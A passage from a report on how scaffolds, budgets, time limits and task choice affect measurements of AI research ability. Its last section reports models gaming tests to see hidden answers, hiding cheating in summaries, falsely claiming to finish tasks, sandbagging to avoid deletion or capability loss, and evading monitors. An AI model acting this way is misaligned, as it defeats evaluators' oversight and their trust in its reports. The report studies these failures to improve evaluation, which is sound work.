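In our training-program example, timing the program serves the same purpose as a Lean check. An agent that cannot run the program has to guess whether a change makes it faster. Timing results are noisy, though, unlike the definite answer from a Lean check, and some research questions have no automatic check. For those, a scaffold can prompt the agent to review its own reasoning, but the agent may repeat its mistake.

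Retries deal with technical faults such as late replies from the developer's server: the scaffold sends the request again instead of ending the attempt.

Agents can also stop too early. Arnal and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in their own scaffold and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 5 solved 20 tasks in Claude Code that it did not solve in the researchers' scaffold. On 18 of these, it took the same mathematical approach both times but stopped before completing the last parts of the proof in the researchers' scaffold. These 18 failures may be spurious and fixable with a reminder in the scaffold.

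### Parallel attempts

An agent may commit itself early to a poor plan and never recover. Running several attempts side by side gives it more chances to start well. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then:

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a one in three chance of solving a task, three attempts give it about a 70% chance of at least one success. But one cannot apply the same calculation to a model's average score to predict its score with more attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 60% of the 72 AutoformBench tasks in a single run. If it had had a 60% chance on every task, it would have solved about 67 of them at least once in three runs. It actually solved 45, one more than in its best single run, because 69 of the 72 tasks had the same outcome every time.

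More attempts help most on tasks where the outcome varies, but only if there is a reliable way to recognise a success. Lean provides one, but on a noisy task like the speedrun, the best of 20 results may just be the luckiest, as in the earlier example of the elicitation gap.

### Reproducing published research

CORE-Bench is closer to everyday research. An agent gets the code and data from a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine, and has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares AI agents on public benchmarks, tested models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then tested Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and got a very different result.

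*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the HAL team, reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code. After the team corrected grading errors, the Claude Code score rose to 95%. HAL's pages *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* list costs of $169 for the CORE-Agent run and $87 for the Claude Code run.

The grading errors affected nine tasks. For example, the scorer rejected some answers because of tiny rounding differences, and one task had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. After checking by hand, the team counted eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct and removed the impossible task. Few of these errors were visible when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. They became visible once an agent could solve most of the tasks, sometimes by a valid method the designers had not expected.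 Scores for better models can therefore need more manual checking, which takes up more of a short evaluation window.

The 36-point gain from changing the scaffold was measured before any of these corrections. The corrections might also have raised the CORE-Agent score, so one shouldn't treat the whole difference between 42% and 95% as an effect of the scaffold and grading on the same run.

Other Claude models responded differently to the same change:

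| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that the older Opus 4.1 was better than Opus 4.5 at reproducing research, while one who used only Claude Code would have concluded the opposite. The HAL team was unsure why the ranking changed. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

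The benchmark leaves out code that takes 45 minutes or more to run and tests only particular results, so even a score of 95% does not mean that Opus 4.5 could reproduce almost any paper. Reproducing a result also requires no new idea, since someone has already shown that the method works.

### More tokens, more money

A larger budget lets an agent test more ideas and recover from more mistakes. OpenAI reports that on cyberattack exercises run by the AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. But in its account, OpenAI does not define the measure of performance or say whether 59% is a relative increase or percentage points. From a starting score of 20%, the first would give about 32% and the second 79%. The 59% is also the largest gain, not the typical one. The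 result is good evidence that 10 million tokens were too few to show what the models could do, but it is not good evidence of how much they would gain on research.

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, measured the effect of budget on open mathematical problems. The benchmark consists of 492 unproven conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and an agent has to prove or disprove each of them in Lean. With $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, or 30%. Across the models tested, the share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. As a rough formula:

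gain in percentage points ≈ 10 × log₁₀(new budget ÷ old budget)

Doubling the budget adds about three points to the score, so an evaluator who spends a tenth of what the claim allows would report a score about ten points too low. The trend showed no clear plateau up to $200 per conjecture, but it must level off eventually because no score can exceed 100%. Adamczewski estimated the effect of smaller budgets from runs with larger ones, but an agent that knows it has only $20 may work differently from one that has spent $20 of $200.

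Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses much harder ones. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, the first in 15 hours for $218 and the second in 16 hours for $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

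An accident in this test shows how much the score depends on where the budget ends. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the software charged for its tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Failed attempts that should have stopped at $300 actually ran until they had spent $545 to $572. During this extra time, Astra disproved a third conjecture, at a true cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the official score. The same run thus gives two solutions with a budget of $300 and three with a budget of about $550. (The correction is imperfect because the scaffold told Astra that it had about $140 left when it had already spent $300, which may have affected how it paced its work.)

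Epoch AI later made further attempts with larger budgets and different scaffolds. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five of the 68 problems across all attempts, at a cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch doesn't treat this result as a benchmark score because the budgets, scaffolds and numbers of attempts varied.

Still, Astra's solutions to the three additional problems each cost more than $300, from $363 to $1,384. Attempts limited to $300 would not have produced any of these solutions, however many were made, so bigger budgets mattered and not just more attempts. Luck mattered too, since Astra solved two of the three problems in only one of three attempts. Neither money nor repetition helped with most of the problems. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the others without solving any.

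Requiring the solution to be written in Lean probably also lowers the score. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the written proof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, largely because it had to prove results that the written version could cite. An agent could therefore have the right idea and run out of money before finishing the Lean proof. On the other hand, the benchmark gives the agent a well-defined problem, and finding a good problem is often the harder part of research.

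According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them through a set of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These solutions show that a low score with $300 per problem is a poor guide to what AI developers can achieve with their own models and resources. They don't show how far the test underestimated Astra, because OpenAI may have used a different model as well as more computing power.

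### More hours

The time limit can change which of two competitors scores higher. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven AI research engineering tasks, such as speeding up code that runs on a graphics chip. Both groups had the same starting solutions and equipment. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

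The 32 hours were a total across several attempts, of which only the best counted, so nobody worked on one solution for that long. The agents, which used models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. This gave them an early lead, but people made better use of additional time. The agents would have seemed much better at this work than experts if the test had lasted only two hours.

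The models tested in RE-Bench are now two years out of date, and newer ones can keep improving their results for days, as Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 did on the NanoGPT speedrun. But RE-Bench gave human experts and agents the same hours and equipment, while the people who set the speedrun record worked with different hours and equipment from the agents. We therefore can't tell from the speedrun whether human experts would overtake the agents, or after how many hours.

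### When a better-known scaffold brings little

METR usually measures time horizons with two scaffolds it chose, and people have asked whether it would get higher results with the coding agents that AI companies have put much effort into improving. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this for two models and finds no clear benefit.

METR usually uses one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The agent then takes the highest-rated action. METR compared ReAct with Claude Code using Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-5.

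To allow for chance, METR repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about the same as a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, although this difference was not statistically significant either. METR also raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and in a preliminary measurement the time horizon barely changed.

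The transcripts suggest some reasons. Claude Code and Codex are meant mainly for working with a human user, who can correct them along the way, but METR's tasks had no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it instead of trying another approach. GPT-5 often finished by offering the absent user further help. METR acknowledged that its adapted versions of the two agents were still rough, and that prompting them not to give up early might moderately improve their performance.

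Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench when Claude Code replaced CORE-Agent, but apparently gained nothing on METR's tasks when Claude Code replaced ReAct. Both the tasks and the replaced scaffolds were different. If CORE-Agent's detailed instructions were limiting Opus 4.5, almost any scaffold that gave the model more freedom might have raised its score. ReAct already gives it that freedom, so Claude Code has less to improve.

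Mathematical benchmarks support this explanation. On AutoformBench, Opus 5 solved 218 of 341 tasks with Claude Code and 211 with the researchers' simpler scaffold. It solved 20 tasks only with Claude Code and 13 only with the simpler scaffold. If the two scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten. Giving Opus 5 the textbook proof added only four solved tasks.

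Adamczewski likewise found no benefit from a more elaborate scaffold with helper agents and persistent memory, or from access to 476,000 mathematics papers. His simple scaffold also did much better than AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate system that had resolved 44 of the same 492 conjectures at a similar cost per solution. But AlphaProof Nexus used a model two to three months older than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so the difference cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone.

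The large gains in these studies mostly came from supplying something the agent needed but lacked, such as a memory of its earlier work or a way to run its code. Replacing one adequate scaffold with another usually changed the score much less. This is fairly good news for an evaluator with ten days, because checking that an agent can remember, run and test its work takes less time than designing an elaborate scaffold. It is less clear whether a simple scaffold is good enough for week-long research attempts, where an agent has to keep track of hundreds of experiments.

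### One scaffold for all models, or one for each?

An evaluator who uses the same scaffold, tasks and budget for every model can be more confident that a difference in scores comes from the models. If the scaffold changes as well, the comparison can become meaningless. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, many news reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far ahead of Sol, so only part of the reported lead came from the change of scaffold.

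Keeping a setup fixed for years is difficult too. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that some of the others were no longer publicly available and some would have required significant changes to the scaffold. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, so the earlier results largely held. But an evaluator who improves a scaffold cannot always retest older models with it.

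A fixed scaffold can also favour one of the models, as CORE-Agent apparently did. The HAL team had assumed that switching models within a scaffold wouldn't affect the comparison much. After the Opus 4.5 result, the team considered looking for scaffolds that suit particular models. It noted that developers have an advantage over outside evaluators because they can train a model to work well with their own scaffold.

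A tuned scaffold gives a better idea of what a model can do, but it makes comparisons harder. If an evaluator spends eight days tuning the setup for a new model and one day on an older model, the new model may score higher only because of the extra work. Tuning also takes time. In its early guidance on testing autonomous abilities, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the recommended elicitation within a month, about twice as long as it had with Claude Opus 5.5.

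OpenAI considers it ideal, but impractical, to draw out the most ability by building a custom scaffold for every combination of task and model. It asks evaluators of its models to at least include a test with Codex, since many users will work with the models that way. This guards against testing a model with an unusually poor scaffold, but Codex won't necessarily give a better result than the evaluator's own scaffold, as METR found with GPT-5.

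ARC Prize will now report both kinds of score, clearly labelled. An evaluator of research ability could do something similar, and METR's conclusions about Opus 5.5 show why both are useful. Comparing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 calls for the same scaffold, or two scaffolds tuned equally, while judging whether Opus 5.5 could automate AI research calls for the best scaffold available for it. In ten business days, an evaluator could first run both models in a familiar scaffold, then use the remaining time to improve the setup on the tasks where Opus 5.5 failed.

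## Can a short test measure open-ended research?

Improving the setup can raise a low score only if the setup was limiting the model's performance. Suppose the agent in our training-program example drops its best idea after one badly designed test. If a general instruction to repeat such tests with more data would have prevented this, the cause is poor elicitation. If the agent ignores that instruction in every scaffold the evaluator tries, the cause is probably a limit of the model.

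Failing to find a better setup doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, but a limit is more likely if the agent fails in the same way in very different setups.

Even perfect elicitation leaves another problem. The tasks may not require the abilities that make someone a good researcher.

### Why is research hard to sample in a few days?

An agent that times a ten-minute training program on one machine can get up to 144 results a day, and apart from noise, each result shows whether the last change helped. An agent that chooses a research question may have to wait months to learn whether the question was worth asking, until other researchers have used or ignored the answer.

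Dead ends are hard to recognise because an experiment can fail even when the idea behind it is right, for example if the experiment was too small to show the effect. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, who estimated that each 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours of work. According to The Decoder, most of that time went into ideas that did not work. An evaluator who watched one of these contributors for two days might see only failures.

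Experts also disagree about which results matter. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Evaluators who have only a few days therefore tend to choose tasks that a program can score. In a passage quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR acknowledged that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgements. It added that few of its tasks require careful use of a limited resource.

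Long tasks are scarce too. In January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR used to estimate time horizons took a person eight hours or longer. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Agents can do very well on long projects with a fixed measure of success. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave an agent 11,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to find the best mix of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent's mix scored 62.8%, compared with 58.8% for a mix that people chose after more than 200,000 chip-hours of experiments. The agent also challenged some of the company's earlier findings and uncovered flaws in the benchmarks. But Hugging Face had chosen the question, the model,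 the training code and the measure of success.

The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected this division of labour. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they asked for harder, more open-ended tests.

Records of real work inside AI companies suggest how much the choice of tasks matters. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam reports that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. He calculates that benchmark trends would predict tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how one measures length, since an expert in the field may need only a tenth of the time that METR's task lengths assume. Correcting for this would still leave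 the predicted tasks three or four times as long as the observed ones.

A short test can therefore be wrong in both directions at once. In the earlier example, the model's best possible score on training programs was 50%, and the evaluator reported 35%. Suppose the same model could answer only 5% of open-ended research questions well enough to publish. Anyone who reads the 35% as a measure of research ability is then 30 points too high, and the error has two parts:

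research ability − reported score = (research ability − best score on the tasks) + (best score on the tasks − reported score)

−30 = (5 − 50) + (50 − 35)

The 15 points in the last bracket are the elicitation gap. Better elicitation would raise the reported score towards 50%, which would be more accurate for training programs but would overstate the model's research ability by 45 points instead of 30.

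### Six days on two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research directly, with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public. The researchers who wrote the paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not have learned the answer in training or found it online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

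The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper examines whether changes to a language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can control its persona, meaning its stable patterns of behaviour. The TabPFN paper studies how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data, before anyone has the correct answers.

On each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can run models from different developers. It had $3,000 in API credits, separate credits for running experiments, web access, and a way to check its remaining time and money. A subagent that could see only the finished paper reviewed the drafts, and the agent could also send them to three outside AI reviewing tools. The original time limit was five days, but the team added a sixth when both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewers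 had rated "Weak Reject".

The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the team had to step in only to fix a fault in OpenClaw. The original authors also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
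| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of API budget spent | Just over a third | About 40% |

Both agents abandoned their better ideas too early. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments with artificial data. With about 110 hours left, it began turning its failures into a paper arguing that no detector of the kind requested could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

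The agents received good criticism but made poor use of it. Their own reviewers never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later, such as the use of hand-picked examples. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and they did not redesign the experiments or start again.

How much such weaknesses slow down an AI company depends on how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research rather than improving well-defined scores, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), two members of the team argue that the parts of research AI can't speed up will limit the overall speedup. For example, if agents did half the work a hundred times as fast and people did the other half at the old speed, research would go just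 under twice as fast.

### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval combines an open-ended search with a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test's first task, in which agents had to invent a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Post-training is the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

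GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper in training. Assessed generously, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Its technique also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and left out gains from picking the best of several near-identical runs. The lower figure is fairer for a developer that pays for chips by the hour.

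Fable 5 made no real improvement, but its result is hard to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5 because, they say, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities on frontier AI research. Unless Epoch AI had a version without that limit, the failure may reflect the restriction rather than the model's underlying ability or the scaffold.

Epoch AI also tried the task with models that already knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper, and in a separate experiment Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text. None matched the paper's score. Astra did best, with a partial version of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that agents still have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

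These extra runs make the main result weaker evidence about invention. If an agent falls short even when given the method, its failure without the method may come from weak execution or from something in the setup that hampers every agent. To measure invention alone, an evaluator would need a task that agents can complete once they have the method.

Both studies also set a high standard. SDPO is one success from a field in which many ideas fail, and most researchers would probably not have invented it with 3,000 GPU-hours. Researchers had months, not six days, to produce the two NeurIPS submissions. An agent can fall well short of either standard and still be as good as many human researchers working under the same limits.

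### Would better elicitation have rescued these agents?

Before the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators whether a stronger scaffold could fix the problem if the agents failed to produce even moderately good work. Three said yes, eight said maybe, and one said no.

Some of the faults were clearly fixable. OpenClaw crashed 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working context each time. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which a simple automatic check could have prevented. In trial runs with extended reasoning turned off, Opus 4.8 only skimmed earlier research and wrote much worse papers.

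The unspent budgets are good evidence against the objection that the agents merely needed more money. They are weaker evidence against the broader objection that better elicitation would have helped, because stopping early can itself be a failure that doesn't reflect an agent's ability. On PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents improve small language models, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up, which a scaffold could do automatically.

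Kirgis and colleagues tried something close to this in their second setup. They gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, inside a loop that restarted the agent, with a fresh review of its paper, whenever it stopped with time and money left. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small tests of different hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real-world dataset, an improvement on the OpenClaw runs, but it still made no new contribution and ran experiments that were too small.

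Persistence alone was therefore not enough, although this agent did run short of money. No main run had both an agent that kept going and a budget that lasted until the end. A scaffold that set aside money for one large experiment and for the writing might have produced a better paper.

The second setup used a different model and scaffold, and the agent failed in much the same way, so faults specific to OpenClaw probably don't explain the failure. A fault common to both setups still could, because the team gave both agents nearly the same instructions. The team also refined its OpenClaw scaffold over several rounds but spent much less time on the Codex one and tried it on only one question. A thorough test of the objection would have put as much work into Codex and used both questions.

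The way the agents handled criticism is harder to blame on the scaffold. They had the objections in writing and could have started a subagent that knew nothing of the failed approach, but they rarely used subagents to start over. The team had also seen a lack of exploration in its trial runs and told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours. That did not work, partly because a subagent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Stricter rules, such as a forced restart after three rejections, might work better.

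*InnovatorBench* reports similar problems with other models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, and a different scaffold. On AI research tasks, its agents were impatient and managed resources poorly. They needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results, so a test that stopped after an afternoon would have missed those results.

The best evidence for the objection comes from a company's test of its own product. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), the company inherent describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained to use coding agents as tools. On 310 tasks, each to reproduce a figure from a published paper, Faraday scored higher than Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. This suggests that better direction can get more research work out of coding agents than the standard scaffolds do. But in a replication task, someone has already chosen the question and found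 the result. Training a new model to direct the agents may also add an ability instead of revealing one they already had.

Two papers are a very small sample. The twelve collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that an agent would earn a weak accept or better. If that forecast was right and the two outcomes were independent, both papers would fall short about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The low scores are stronger evidence than the two rejections alone, since neither paper came close to acceptance.

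The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan also disclose that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. Bias could have lowered the scores, but it can't explain every weakness. For example, the TabPFN agent's proposed detector scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AI reviewers offer a partial check on this bias, though one of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were poor, nobody can tell whether the reviewers that rejected them would have recognised a good one.

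Poor judgement about which experiments would settle a question looks more like a limit of these models than a fault in the setup. There is much weaker evidence that no scaffold could have got the models' papers accepted. Neither study tested Claude Opus 5.5, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on their task than models would have done a year ago.

### When do more days help?

Extra days help most when the failures are fixable, because they allow more rounds of testing and fixes. If each attempt takes six days, as in the shadow evaluations, and there is a day between rounds, four rounds take 27 days, about twice the whole window METR had with Opus 5.5.

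Two rounds take 13 days, which fits into ten business days only if they span two weekends and the evaluator needs no time for setup or writing. One round is more realistic, but the evaluator could still run several different scaffolds side by side. If one scaffold does much better, the others were not bringing out the model's full ability. If all of them fail in the same way, the model itself is more likely to be the limit, though the evaluator might still find a fix with a few more rounds.

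Extending the test helps much less if its tasks do not require the ability being measured. An evaluator who spends another month on the speedrun will learn more about how well the model speeds up training, but very little about whether it can choose a question or recognise that a result is unimportant. Testing those abilities requires different tasks, which evaluators can prepare before they have the model.

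Before the test, an evaluator could, for instance, collect ten unpublished research questions and recruit the researchers who wrote them as reviewers. It could then run all ten in parallel for six days of the test window. Under Kirgis and colleagues' limits, this would cost up to $30,000 in API credits, plus the computing time for experiments. The reviewers could do their work after access ends, but their reviews might come too late to affect the release.

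Expert time would probably be harder to find than access to the model. Each review takes several days of work by an expert on that exact question. Kapoor and Narayanan's team also spent over a hundred hours analysing logs to understand why the agents had failed, and a larger study would need more.

METR has been changing its tasks to keep up with better models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on longer tasks and on tasks that call for judgement. Any difference between the September and November results for Opus 5.5 could come from the new tasks, better elicitation, or both. To separate these effects, METR would have to repeat the September tasks with the November setup.

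## How can a short test overstate or misread a model's ability?

An agent can score well on a research task without doing the research, or fail a task it could have done. Evaluators find many of these misleading scores by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Reading them takes time, and in a short testing window the same staff also have to run the tests.

### Reward hacking

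Reward hacking makes a score too high. In our training-program example, an agent might interfere with the timer so it shows eight minutes when the program still takes ten. METR calls such behaviour cheating, which it defines to include exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids.

In June 2026, METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In some runs, the model exploited weaknesses in the setup to learn about hidden tests or expected answers. METR had to decide how to count these runs, and its estimate of the 50% time horizon changed more than twentyfold depending on the choice:

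| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success, then finds the length at which that chance is 50%. Few of its tasks are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail, so disputed runs on those tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the runs with cheating, it had no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

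METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work as instructed. But a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Leaving out the runs with cheating probably makes the figure too high if the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, because the remaining runs are the ones that were going well.

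METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. This was reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than a measurement by METR would have been, because OpenAI developed the model and METR could not tell from the trend whether the new model had departed from it.

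According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If METR had run out of time before this review, it could have reported more than twice the corrected figure.

Cheating rates also depend on the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in the AI Security Institute's tests of cyberattack ability, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task can affect the rate. OpenAI suggests that training the model to be more persistent may have led it to keep trying in ways the tests did not allow. If so, reminding a model not to give up can fix some spurious failures but could also produce more false successes. An evaluator who adds such a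 reminder would have to check for cheating again.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how much work this checking takes. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. The runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process, including setup and elicitation, typically takes at least one to two weeks. If one run in ten needs review and two people each spend half an hour on it, the review takes 100 hours, or about four working days for a team of three. The illustrative ten-day calendar left one day for reading transcripts.

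Testers who save time by reading only the agent's final summary may be misled, because the summary may be false. The AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. The model often played down or omitted its cheating in its summary, even though it described it as cheating in its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

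An evaluator can also use impossible tasks to check the scorer. No agent can complete them honestly, so any success the scorer records must be false. A few such tasks would quickly show whether a scorer is easy to fool, although one that passes may still have weaknesses on the real tasks.

### Sandbagging and awareness of being tested

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, makes a model's score too low. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a hidden note saying that models with high chemistry scores would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 also sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing capabilities.

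Apollo's standard way to detect sandbagging is to ask a model the same kind of questions with and without a reason to do badly, then compare the scores. In its test of GPT-5.5, the reason was that a high score might block the model's release or trigger unlearning, which is training that removes an ability. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of questions correctly in the main test, despite an incentive to score below 50%. In two simpler tests, it scored 100% with and without the incentive.

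However, in the main test, 52% of the samples with the incentive showed at least moderate signs that the model recognised it was in an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without the incentive. In some, the model explicitly called the test a sandbagging or deception evaluation. It may have answered correctly because it recognised the test, and it might behave differently with a similar incentive in a less obvious one.

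The other 48% of samples are some evidence against this explanation. Only 0.4% of all answers were wrong, so the model must have answered over 99% of these samples correctly, even though it showed no clear sign of recognising the test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. O'Brien cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said it thought it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

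This makes the results for GPT-5.6 Sol hard to interpret. Apollo found that it mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may be less aware of tests, or its awareness may just be less visible. (One can't compare such rates between system cards, since the GPT-5.5 card gives 22.1% for the checkpoint Apollo tested then.) In one sandbagging test, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. In another, its accuracy did not drop when it had an incentive to answer incorrectly.

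OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted in an ordinary test, but it means evaluators can be less reassured when they find no sign of sandbagging.

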